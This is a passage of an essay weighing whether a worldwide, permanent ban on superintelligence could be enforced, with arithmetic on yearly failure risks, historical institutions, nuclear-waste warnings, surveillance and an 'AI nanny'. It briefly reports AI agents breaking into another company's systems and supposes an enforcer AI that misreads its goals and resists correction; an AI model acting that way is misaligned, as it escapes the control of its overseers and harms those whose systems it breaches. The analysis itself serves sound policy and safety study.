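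Some newer evidence points the other way. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Governments may take such warnings more seriously than those of campaigners, because they come from people who would profit from continuing to build advanced AI.

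Roussel and colleagues acknowledge many of the model's simplifications. It has two players and one move, treats each country as a single decision-maker, and ends when somebody builds superintelligence. They expect that adding more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

In the paper's model, two states that pause are still in a slow, careful race, which one of them eventually wins safely. Each state's hope of winning is part of what makes pausing attractive. Under a permanent ban, nobody wins. Suppose each state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, the same as its even chance in the slow race. If its rival has truly stopped, a state that cheats without being caught will eventually win, so cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. That is better than 0.5 unless C is above 2.3, compared with 1.6 before. If the state puts no value on a world without superintelligence, C has to be above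 5.7 to deter cheating. A selfish government therefore has more reason to cheat on a permanent ban than on the paper's moratorium.

Good inspection can make up the difference by making cheating less likely to succeed. Suppose a government has no fear of catastrophe, so C is zero, and would gain 0.35 from successful cheating. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten before they finish, the expected gain falls to 0.035, and a penalty worth about 4% of a safe win is enough to deter it. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be worth more than three safe wins. Inspectors might catch nine in ten while building superintelligence requires a data centre that satellites can see, but not once the hardware fits in a garage.

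## What would keep a ban in force for thousands of years?

Inspectors who catch nine cheats in ten can make cheating not worth the risk for a government today. Bostrom's third condition, permanence, requires much more, because a failure whose risk looks negligible in any one year can become almost certain over tens of thousands of years.

### How small the yearly risk has to be

The annual breakdown probability, p, is the chance that the ban fails for good in a given year, so a breach that governments discover and stop doesn't count. If p stays the same and the years are independent, the ban survives n years with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the ban has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium.

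If a ban has the same risk p of ending each year, it has at least even odds of lasting n years only when (1 − p)^n is at least one half. For long periods, the highest risk that meets this condition is very close to 0.693 divided by n, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| How long the ban must last | Yearly risk for even odds | Yearly risk for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 9,490 |
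| 10,000 years | 1 in 14,400 | 1 in 94,900 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.44 million | 1 in 9.49 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1.44 billion | 1 in 9.49 billion |

No government could tell from experience whether its ban met the 10,000-year target. A ban with a 1 in 14,400 risk of failing each year has a 99% chance of lasting a century, and one with a 1 in 1,000 risk has a 90% chance, so a century without failure would barely distinguish them. Yet the riskier ban has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

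A ban with a constant yearly risk of failure is certain to fail eventually, like Bostrom's cycles of collapse and recovery. A ban has a chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on, it shrinks too slowly. The chance of surviving n years is then 99/(99 + n), which is about 1% for 10,000 years and keeps falling towards zero. If the risks are instead 1 in 10², 1 in 11², 1 in 12² and so on, they add up to only about 0.105, and the ban has a 90% chance of never failing.

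*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the same demanding condition for anything with a lifespan. On the second pattern, the yearly risk must fall to 1 in 10,000 after 90 years and 1 in a million after 990, and keep falling. If some kind of war or blunder will always have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the ban each year, the ban will eventually end.

### Attempts and successes

The yearly risk of the ban ending is roughly the number of serious attempts to break or repeal it each year, multiplied by the share that succeed. If there is one attempt a decade, the ban has an even chance of lasting 10,000 years only if each attempt has no more than about a 1 in 1,440 chance of success. The limit is 1 in 14,400 with an attempt every year, and 1 in 145 with one a century. Policing mainly reduces the share of attempts that succeed, while a strong taboo reduces the number of people who try.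 The 2015 declaration against gene-edited babies failed at what may have been the first serious attempt.

This simple model assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If people make ten attempts a century and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a ban has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If successes instead occur only in the one century in 1,000 when enforcement breaks down and every attempt works, the chance rises to 90%. Correlation between safeguards, however, makes a ban weaker. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in 1,000 fail together one time in a million, but a war that closes both the inspectorate and the chip registry could disable both safeguards at once.

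The model also leaves out learning. After a failed attempt, inspectors can fix the weaknesses it exposed, but the next group of cheats can study why it failed. Better algorithms may also keep reducing the computing power cheats need.

Not knowing p also greatly changes the result. If p is exactly 0.5%, a ban has less than one chance in a billion billion of lasting 10,000 years. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1%, its average is still 0.5%, but by Ord's formula the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1%. Almost all of that 1% comes from the possibility that p is below 0.05%.

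The same reasoning helps explain the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. Each year a ban survives is evidence that its risk of ending was low all along, so its likely remaining life can grow even if the ban gets no stronger. In one version of the effect, a thing's median remaining life equals its current age. A ban that had held for a century would then have a 1% chance of reaching 10,000 years, and it would have to reach 10,000 years before it had even odds of lasting another 10,000.

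Ord adds that the effect fades if the risk cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. If p were somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the 1% chance in the earlier example would drop to about 1 in 2 million. The prospects for a very long ban therefore depend on whether human institutions can ever have a yearly risk close to zero.

### How long institutions last

States have not come close to the stability such a ban would need. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found that the lifetimes of empires follow an exponential distribution with a typical scale of 300 years, which is what a constant yearly risk of ending of about 1 in 300 would produce. That is 48 times the yearly risk at which a ban would have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years.

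Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found a different pattern among premodern states: the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They studied 324 states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, and a few lasted much longer than usual, though no Chinese dynasty of the past two millennia lasted much beyond 300 years. The two results disagree about young states, but in neither does the risk keep falling with age, as it would have to for a ban to last for ever.

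Constitutions and companies are even more fragile. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton put the life expectancy of a national constitution at about 19 years. *The mortality of companies* (2015) reviews research showing that company lifespans also roughly follow an exponential distribution, which researchers have confirmed for Italian, Spanish and French firms. On this evidence, an old firm is about as likely to close next year as a young one.

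A ban could outlive the states that signed it if each successor state adopted it. If 200 countries each had a change of state every 300 years, there would be about 6,700 such handovers in 10,000 years. If any failed handover ended the ban, each could have at most about a 1 in 9,600 chance of failing for the ban to have an even chance of lasting that long. In practice, the requirement is less strict because other countries could often get a small defector to comply again, but a failure in one of the strongest states might be enough to end the ban.

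Some organisations have lasted much longer than a typical empire. The Catholic Church is nearly 2,000 years old, and the Japanese temple builder Kongō Gumi, which tradition dates to 578, stayed independent until 2006. But a few very old institutions would exist even if nothing made them more durable than the rest. If 1,000 institutions each had a 1 in 300 chance of ending every year, about 35 would remain after 1,000 years and about one after 2,000 years. That last one would still have a 1 in 300 chance of ending the next year, but a historian who studied only that institution might credit its survival to wise rules or loyal members.

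Old organisations have also survived partly by changing their rules. In 1179 a council of the Catholic Church denied Christian burial to open moneylenders, but by 1917 canon law allowed lending at legal rates of interest. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that the societies that came through crises and lived much longer "had to reinvent themselves in the process". An organisation that enforces a permanent ban has to adapt to thousands of years of change while keeping its central rule the same.

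Some rules have lasted with little change. Observant Jews have refused to eat pork for well over 2,000 years, through the loss of their state and their temple, and for most of that time without a police force to enforce the rule. This is probably better evidence that a ban could last than any empire's survival, because the prohibition itself survived. But unlike a ban on superintelligence, the rule against pork can survive many violations, and it never had to bind the whole world.

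### Warning people about buried waste

The closest practical work on this problem concerns nuclear waste. In the early 1980s the US Department of Energy convened the Human Interference Task Force to consider how to stop people from accidentally digging into waste long after everyone had forgotten it. The task force concluded in *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities* (1984) that planners could make such interference much less likely for "perhaps thousands of years".

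One of its consultants was Thomas Sebeok, a scholar of signs and communication. Languages change too much for a single message to last 10,000 years, so Sebeok (1982), in *Pandora's Box*, proposed a relay. The first message would address only the next three generations and include a request to rewrite it in about 250 years for the people living then. The rewritten version would include the same request. Over 10,000 years this makes 40 renewals, and each needs a 98.3% chance of success for even odds that none fails.

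Sebeok saw that later generations might ignore the request, so he proposed what he called an "atomic priesthood", a self-perpetuating committee of physicists, linguists, anthropologists and other experts, independent of any government. Its members would know the truth about the site, while everybody else would get an invented legend and a yearly ritual, a "false trail" meant to keep them away out of superstition. He asked folklore specialists whether anything like this had ever worked. The nearest parallel they could think of was the curses on the tombs of Egyptian pharaohs, which had not deterred robbers.

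Later work dealt with an actual site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository for military waste in salt beds about 2,150 feet under New Mexico. In 1990 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford and three other experts estimated the chance that somebody would break into it by accident in the 10,000 years after active control ended. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, put that chance between 1% and 25%, and gave only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the United States would control the area for the whole period. Attention had already lapsed at a site about six miles away, where the government had exploded an underground nuclear device in a test called Gnome. Less than 30 years after the test, the only marker was weathering and had visibly moved.

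The greatest danger in their estimates was a "seesaw", in which technology declines and people then rebuild it. One set of estimates put the chance of a seesaw at 40% and the chance of intrusion if it happened at 10%, which accounts for nearly all of the 4% total. Steady progress and steady decline each carried a risk of only 1 in 1,000, because people who keep their technology know about radiation and those who lose it can't drill deep enough. People who are rebuilding may be able to drill that deep before they learn about radiation.

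Collapse and recovery could also endanger an AI ban. A recovering society could have computers again before it had inspectors or remembered why its ancestors wanted inspectors.

In *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, Trauth, Hora and Guzowski (1993) asked 13 specialists to design warnings for the WIPP nuclear waste repository and judge how well they would work. The specialists gave the markers a 40% to 85% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but were much less sure that anyone would understand them. One expert gave the markers a 70% chance of surviving in a society with little technology, but only a 1% chance that people drilling for water there would read them correctly, so a 0.7% chance of both. For advanced societies, estimates of the chance of a correct reading ranged from 40% to 99%.

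The designers also rejected anything like Sebeok's false trail. They said the messages should be truthful and should not try to frighten or mislead people. The case for honesty is practical as well as moral, since a society that exposes one lie about a danger may stop believing in the danger.

A failure chance of 1% to 25% over 10,000 years means a yearly risk between about 1 in a million and 1 in 35,000, which is better than the target for an AI ban. But most of that safety comes from the site. Benford and colleagues estimated only about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that random drilling in the area would hit the repository. (They multiply this by a century of ignorant drilling and get 1%, but the result should be about 10%.) The planners also had to consider only accidents, and Trauth and colleagues assumed that people who understood the warning would stay away. People who break an AI ban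 will often understand the warning and want the machine anyway.

### The dilemma of knowledge

To recognise a forbidden AI training run disguised as weather forecasting, inspectors need to know how such runs work, and to keep a list of approved methods, they need to know which other methods are dangerous. An inspectorate that keeps this knowledge up to date for thousands of years also preserves much of what someone would need to know to build the banned AI.

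If only a small group of keepers held the knowledge, they would resemble Sebeok's priesthood, and any of them could leak it. Bostrom mentions that hiring more guards can make a site less secure, because an attacker has a better chance of recruiting one of them. If 1,000 keepers served at a time and each served for 30 years, about 333,000 people would hold the secret over 10,000 years. For an even chance that none of them betrayed it, each keeper's chance of doing so could be no higher than about 1 in 480,000. Even the Soviet germ-weapons programme eventually had a defector. A leak would matter most once advanced AI could be built with little equipment, because the stolen knowledge is useless without enough computing power.

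Destroying the knowledge instead would remove the keepers, but it would also leave nobody who knew why AI was banned. People who still had mathematics, electricity and an interest in how brains work could discover it again. They probably would if Bostrom is right in his conjecture that continued research eventually yields every important capability. A society could prevent this by also giving up computers and most of science, but that is a far larger sacrifice than giving up superintelligence.

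A compromise is to preserve the warning but not the knowledge of how to build advanced AI. Future generations would learn that machines can out-think people, and that their ancestors judged this too dangerous to try. But knowing that a thing is possible encourages people to look for it, and a warning without evidence is easy to dismiss. In one of the scenarios that Benford and colleagues wrote, archaeologists from a poor future state find the remains of the markers at WIPP, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. Some argue that nobody would have built such an elaborate system unless there was a danger. Others reply that no danger could last for more than 500 years and that the place was probably a shrine. The second group wins, largely because the goods underground look valuable, and the archaeologists start digging.

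A cruder rule, like the Erewhonians' cut-off date, takes less knowledge to enforce. Inspectors who destroyed every computer above a certain size wouldn't have to know what a training run is. But the people who lost harmless machines would have a lasting reason to want the rule repealed. A precise ban is easier to live with, but it leaves in place more of what someone would need to break it.

### Changed minds, war and collapse

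A ban can end without anyone violating it, because people may stop wanting it. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and by 1981 every country had abolished it, so two centuries are enough to reverse the law on something as basic as owning people. Ten thousand years is 50 times as long. Some prohibitions seem nearly permanent, such as those against incest and against murder within one's own group. But these are supported by instinct or by needs that every society shares, and a ban on advanced AI might have neither kind of support.

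People may also lose confidence in the ban without changing their values. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer signing as H.F. asked why humanity couldn't simply accept the human condition and do without AGI for more than 10,000 years. In January 2024, after discussing the question with other readers, H.F. added a note that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic. If governments came to the same view, each would have a reason to prepare for the ban to end, and those preparations could help end it.

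War gives a government a different reason to break a ban, because a country that expects to lose everything may accept a risk it would refuse in peacetime. In 1899 many of the great powers agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the agreement did not cover because they were not projectiles. If a war on that scale came once a century, a ban would need more than a 99% chance of surviving each one to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years. Institutions run by AI might follow their instructions through a war more reliably than people do, but depending on them would defeat much of the ban's purpose.

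A collapse of civilization would at first prevent anyone from building superintelligence, because there would be no chip factories or reliable electricity, and existing computers would fail within decades. Unless humanity went extinct, the collapse would probably be temporary, but the loss of inspectors, treaties and records might be permanent. The survivors' descendants would need to find, read and believe a warning about superintelligence before they rebuilt the factories. According to the estimates for WIPP, people with the least technology are the least likely to understand a 10,000-year-old warning. They would also have to pass it on for many generations before it was of any use to them.

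## Would enforcing the ban require the technology it forbids?

No human institution has been as stable as a 10,000-year ban would require, so supporters of a ban might look for stronger tools, such as cameras that watch everybody or an AI that guards against other AIs. Bostrom's fourth condition for a chosen plateau limits which tools they can use, because it requires that whatever makes the ban worldwide and permanent must not itself end the human condition.

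### Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

Bostrom makes the point in a few sentences, which come to this:

1. A ban produces a plateau only if it is worldwide and permanent.
2. Ordinary laws and customs are too weak to achieve that. It would take something like technology that changes what people want, or surveillance that steers humanity along a fixed path.
3. Tools that powerful would change human life as deeply as the technologies people had given up, either directly or through their effects on culture and politics.
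4. A world that has changed that much is posthuman, so it is not on a plateau.

If all four premises are true, the tools that secure the plateau also end it. Bostrom makes a weaker claim, saying only that one would "have to wonder" whether they would.

The third premise depends heavily on how he defines a posthuman condition. One of his markers is near-complete control over what most people see, hear and feel most of the time. Another covers any other change as profound as those he lists. Worldwide mind control would surely qualify under that last marker, but surveillance might not. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Their surveillance made life worse, but people still lived recognizably human lives. Surveillance for a single forbidden activity might change people less than that did.

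The second premise is also open to doubt. If dangerous AI always needs a large data centre, ordinary inspections might be enough, at least while governments want them to work. The premise is stronger if one person in a garage could build it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) estimates that when a tiny number of people could cause a disaster, halving the number who want to might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. If a million people wanted to build dangerous AI, halving that number would still leave half a million. Persuasion would have to work on almost everyone, and he doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature could achieve that.

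Whether enforcement needs advanced AI is a separate question from whether it passes Bostrom's test. In the Safehold novels, Langhorne alters the colonists' memories, which fails the test without involving any AI. A ban could also leave human life much as it is and still depend on the machines it was supposed to prevent.

### Treaties, inspectors and taboo

The mildest enforcer combines the system in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a public that thinks building superintelligence is wrong. Governments track chips and inspectors visit data centres. This requires no AI beyond what already exists, and it easily meets the fourth condition because most people would notice little difference in their lives.

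Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft agreement, members would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The agreement could also lead to authoritarian rule in some ways, though they think the present course carries more of that risk. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction near 10%, as they say many experts do, should consider these drawbacks small by comparison.

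But the agreement would fail if a great power left, or if better algorithms let people train dangerous AI on hardware that inspectors can't find.

### Closing the chip factories

Governments could respond to cheaper AI by making computers scarce. A factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build, so governments could agree by treaty to close the few that exist and let the world's current chips wear out. Bostrom thinks restricting materials and equipment works well against some dangers but fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. Chips are everywhere today, but the existing ones would not last for thousands of years.

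How much people would lose depends on how far back computing would have to go. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, performed about 10^12 operations a second. At that speed, it would take about 32,000 years to perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and about 320 years to perform 10^22. People limited to the chips of 1997 could keep email, word processors and simple websites, but they would lose smartphones, streaming video, the best weather forecasts and much medical research. Even this limit might not prevent dangerous AI, because ASCI Red could perform 10^20 operations in about three years, and nobody knows whether so few could ever be enough to produce it.

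This enforcer also leaves the human condition intact, since people in 1997 were living in it. Inspectors would need little expertise, because a chip factory is huge, uses a lot of electricity and depends on specialised suppliers. The weakness is that all armies would have a reason to rebuild the factories, since better chips also improve missiles and codebreaking. Everybody who remembered smartphones would have a reason to let them.

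Bostrom rejects a still broader version, in which people stop developing technology altogether. He considers it unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He favours giving up particular lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. Closing the chip factories falls somewhere between giving up one line of work and stopping all technological development, and is probably closer to the latter.

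### Watching everybody

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would very probably devastate civilization if the world stayed organised as it is now, with states unable to stop every dangerous individual and no global body able to stop every dangerous state. Bostrom imagines, for example, a nuclear bomb that anybody could make from glass, metal and batteries. A superintelligence that somebody could train at home might also be a black ball.

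He illustrates an adequate defence with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. He calls it a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. AI software classifies the wearer's activity in real time. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Encryption wouldn't protect a secret AI project, because the tags would capture everything the project's members typed or had on their screens.

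Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. That figure is a target price, not an estimate of the tags' actual cost. For today's 8.2 billion people, it would come to about $1.15 trillion a year, still just under 1% of an output of roughly $120 trillion. He thinks the system might save money by preventing ordinary crime. Staffing also looks manageable. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a year and an officer spent ten minutes on each case, the work would require about 760,000 full-time officers.

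The computing power needed for surveillance is a bigger problem for an AI ban, because it could also be used to train the AI that the ban forbids. Suppose a small model with a billion weights examines one video frame a second from each tag, using 5 × 10^11 operations per frame. Watching 8.2 billion people would then take about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, which in practice would require some 8 million H100 chips. If somebody used the enforcers' chips for training instead, they would reach the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 operations in about four minutes and 10^28 in four weeks.

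Engineers could reduce this danger by putting the processing inside the tags, or by building chips that can run a fixed model but not train one. Keeping the software simple would be harder. Good image recognition may be enough to spot somebody assembling a bomb, but telling forbidden AI research from permitted statistics requires understanding the mathematics on the screen. As the forbidden methods grew subtler, enforcers would want a more capable model to recognise them, and this would push enforcers towards the systems they were supposed to prevent.

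It is debatable whether people wearing the tags would still be in the human condition. They would fall in love, grow old and die as people do now. But Bostrom himself thinks people who are constantly recorded might become guarded and conventional, and nobody knows how that would affect a culture over a hundred generations.

Policing individuals would also not end the rivalry between states. Bostrom's example is a race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless. A government that monitors every home can still join that race, so he concludes that some dangers require strong global governance as well. He adds that one dominant superpower could in theory provide it by force.

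### One machine to stop the others

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed handing enforcement entirely to a machine. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AGI perhaps as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its mission and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

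Goertzel does not want a permanent ban. One of the five premises of his argument is that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable, and he chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, does allow for a version that holds back superintelligence "eternally". (He has not become a supporter of slower development either. Goertzel (2023), in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, opposed the pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for.)

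A machine this capable would be a superintelligence by most definitions, so building it to enforce the ban would violate the ban. It would also fail Bostrom's fourth condition, because Goertzel wants it to abolish disease and involuntary death, which would raise life expectancy far past 500 years. Its designers could leave out those goals, but people would still live under the supervision of a superior mind, which is much of what Joy and Aguirre want to avoid.

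Making a nanny AI safe is the harder problem. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming any safe superintelligence. Goertzel thinks the nanny would be much easier to build, because it would not have to keep its goals stable while redesigning itself into something far more intelligent. That removes one difficult problem, but its designers would still have to specify what they want, make sure the machine has understood them, and keep the ability to correct it. Goertzel admits there is no perfect solution if the machine misinterprets its goals. He would tell it to stay open-minded about that possibility, but it could misinterpret this instruction too.

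The 200-year limit would at least end some mistakes. A permanent nanny has no such limit, so its designers would have to get everything right the first time. If they could, they would already have met the main safety condition for lifting a conditional ban, and people who feared only loss of control would have little reason to want the nanny.

| Enforcer | What it needs | How it could fail | What it costs | AI it uses |
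|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties, inspectors and taboo | Hardware that inspectors can find, and great powers that stay willing | A great power leaves, or dangerous AI becomes cheap | Forgone AI, some secrecy, industry losses | Little or none |
| Closing chip factories | Agreement to give up advanced chips | A country rebuilds in order to arm itself | Most computing since the 1990s | None |
| Mass surveillance | A tag on everyone, and power over every state | Rulers abuse it, or its software misses clever research | Privacy, and about 1% of output at Bostrom's price | Advanced, and under pressure to improve |
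| AI nanny | A safe superhuman AI | It misreads its goals and resists correction | Human control | What the ban forbids |

### What AGI could do for permanence

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) how AGI could hold an institution to its founders' goals for far longer than people could. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue those goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

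An institution could first store an exact digital copy of a mind that understands what the founders wanted, and keep duplicates in many places. Computers could then correct errors by comparing the copies and repairing any that differ. Suppose ten sites each have an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the surviving sites replace any lost copies before the next year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20, far below the yearly risk that would threaten even a billion-year ban.

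The text of the First Amendment to the US Constitution has not changed since 1791, but judges have changed what it means in practice many times. AGI could preserve a mind that interprets a rule, along with the rule's text. An official unsure how an old rule applied to a new invention could then start up a copy of the original mind and ask it.

AGIs could also enforce the ban. Human officials retire and take bribes, and the next generation may disagree with them. An institution staffed by loyal AGIs could check each one against the stored originals and replace any whose goals had drifted. Little could then end it except an intelligent opponent or a catastrophe that destroyed every copy. This assumes that somebody knows how to make an AGI loyal.

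The idea is speculative. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a much fuller argument, but nobody has tested an institution of this kind for even a year.

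If Finnveden and colleagues are right, a world with AGI could use it to enforce a ban on further AI almost for ever. A world that had banned AGI would have to rely on schools, elections and loyal inspectors, so the people who most want a permanent ban would have given up the best tool for maintaining it. They could still succeed, since the argument shows only that AGI could be sufficient, not that it is necessary, and the Jewish prohibition on pork has lasted for over two millennia without it. But nobody has described a comparably reliable method that uses only human beings.

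The AI tools that could help enforce a ban could also preserve something terrible. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* warns that if advanced AI causes explosive growth, many new ways to make institutions last could arrive in quick succession. A ban would deny these tools to inspectors, but also to tyrants who could use them to stay in power.

### Could the enforcer become a tyrant?

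The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have had trouble with succession. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors abandoned much of what the two men had stood for. Freer and richer countries also showed people under these governments that they could live differently. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and technology might help it screen out disloyal successors or keep its leaders alive.

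Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He acknowledged that these were guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows roughly how much protection he saw in having many governments.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, applied a similar worry to AI in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), arguing that a body strong enough to enforce a halt everywhere could itself become a global tyranny. Bostrom also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must consent before it operates and each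 sees only what it needs. Those safeguards would have to last as long as a permanent ban did, and would face the same yearly risks of breaking down.

His paper argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to want stronger surveillance and global governance. It makes no overall recommendation, because it leaves open whether other reasons outweigh this one. Critics can miss this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the panopticon as a one-size-fits-all antidote, and its author conceded in the comments that this was sloppy.

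Continuing to build AI could also lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues warn that governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression, and a ban enforced through treaties would deny them some of those tools. But a ban enforced through surveillance would give up most of AI's benefits while keeping the part most useful to a dictator.

Supporters of a ban can reply that arms control has worked without a world government or cameras in people's homes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, in which the United States and Britain limited their warships on the Great Lakes, is still in force.

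This is a good answer for a ban lasting decades. The MIRI draft borrows many of its mechanisms from arms control, and most of the hardware that would need monitoring is expensive and concentrated. The analogy with arms control is weaker on reliability. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention that bans them. The world survived both failures, but it might not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence. Bostrom also points out that the superpowers achieved only limited nuclear disarmament in decades of trying, even though every side accepted that the danger was real.

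The reply holds over thousands of years only if dangerous AI stays expensive to build. Nuclear inspectors don't need to watch private homes because making bomb material takes large plants. If a kitchen appliance could enrich uranium, they would need something much more like the panopticon. An AI treaty could come to require the same through small amendments. Its members might begin with a limit of 16 chips and lower it each time algorithms improved, until inspectors were searching homes. Nobody would have to vote for total surveillance, and Bostrom thinks it could arrive gradually, through a series of conveniences.

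A strong taboo could prevent this drift. So could the technology itself, if dangerous AI always needed a large amount of computing power, but no treaty can determine how much it needs.

### Other routes to superhuman minds

A ban that covered only AI would leave at least two other ways to create minds that surpass today's people, and those minds might then build the forbidden AI.

In whole brain emulation, or uploading, technicians would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons in software, and run the result on a computer. Bostrom notes that copying such a mind might take only minutes or hours, and the emulation might run thousands of times faster than a biological brain. A thousand copies of one gifted computer scientist, each running a thousand times faster, would do a million years of work every year.

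A limit on training compute would not cover brain emulation, because an emulation gets its abilities from the scanned brain and needs no training. Limits on owning chips would restrict it for a time. If an emulation needed 10^18 operations a second to run at normal speed, it would take about 2,000 H100s. If Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 were enough, it would take two, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep that many without declaring them. The real figure is probably higher, since Carlsmith was estimating the compute needed to match the brain's abilities, and simulating its neurons is likely to be less efficient.

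Emulation is still a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. But a permanent ban has to deal with whatever people can do in a thousand years, so it would have to cover emulation too. This should be fairly easy to add, at least at first, because nobody depends on emulations today and the treaty could leave ordinary brain research and medical scanning alone.

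The other route is biological. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, imagines people rewriting their own genomes, generation after generation, until they become superintelligent. A less dramatic method is embryo selection. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that picking the most promising of ten embryos might add about 11 IQ points, and that repeating the selection over five generations might add up to 65. Today's genetic predictors are much weaker than those figures assume, but a permanent ban would leave plenty of time to improve them.

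Enhanced people would not themselves break a ban on superintelligent machines, but they would end the plateau if enough of them far surpassed the cleverest people alive today, which is another of Bostrom's markers of a posthuman condition. They would also be better at discovering algorithms that let a small computer do dangerous things. Enhanced inspectors would be better at catching such work, but they would have to catch it every time.

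Banning enhancement would mean policing fertility clinics and perhaps pregnancies, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. It might also make tyranny more likely. Caplan put the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5%. He thought cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality would lower that to 3% if parents could use it freely, but raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

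A ban could reasonably cover emulation but not parents' choices, which would leave society freer at some extra risk. As in *Dune*, though, it would also give more people a reason to take the route that was still legal.

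## How would a civilization that stopped fare?

If the ban held, and nobody created superhuman minds by scanning brains or selecting embryos either, people would still face every other danger. They would also have to support themselves without superintelligence.

### Natural dangers

Natural hazards would be the smallest problem for a civilization that gave up advanced AI. *Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for at least 200,000 years, nearly all of them without science. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview about his book of the same name, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the natural risk of extinction must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, because humans would otherwise be unlikely to have survived 2,000 centuries.

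Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, work out the limit in detail. They treat the yearly risk as constant, as in the arithmetic for how long a ban might survive. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of humanity surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they are nearly certain that the true risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, which makes a higher risk unlikely but not absurd. They also repeat the calculation for the 2 million years since the first members of the genus *Homo*, which lowers the second limit to a tenth of its value.

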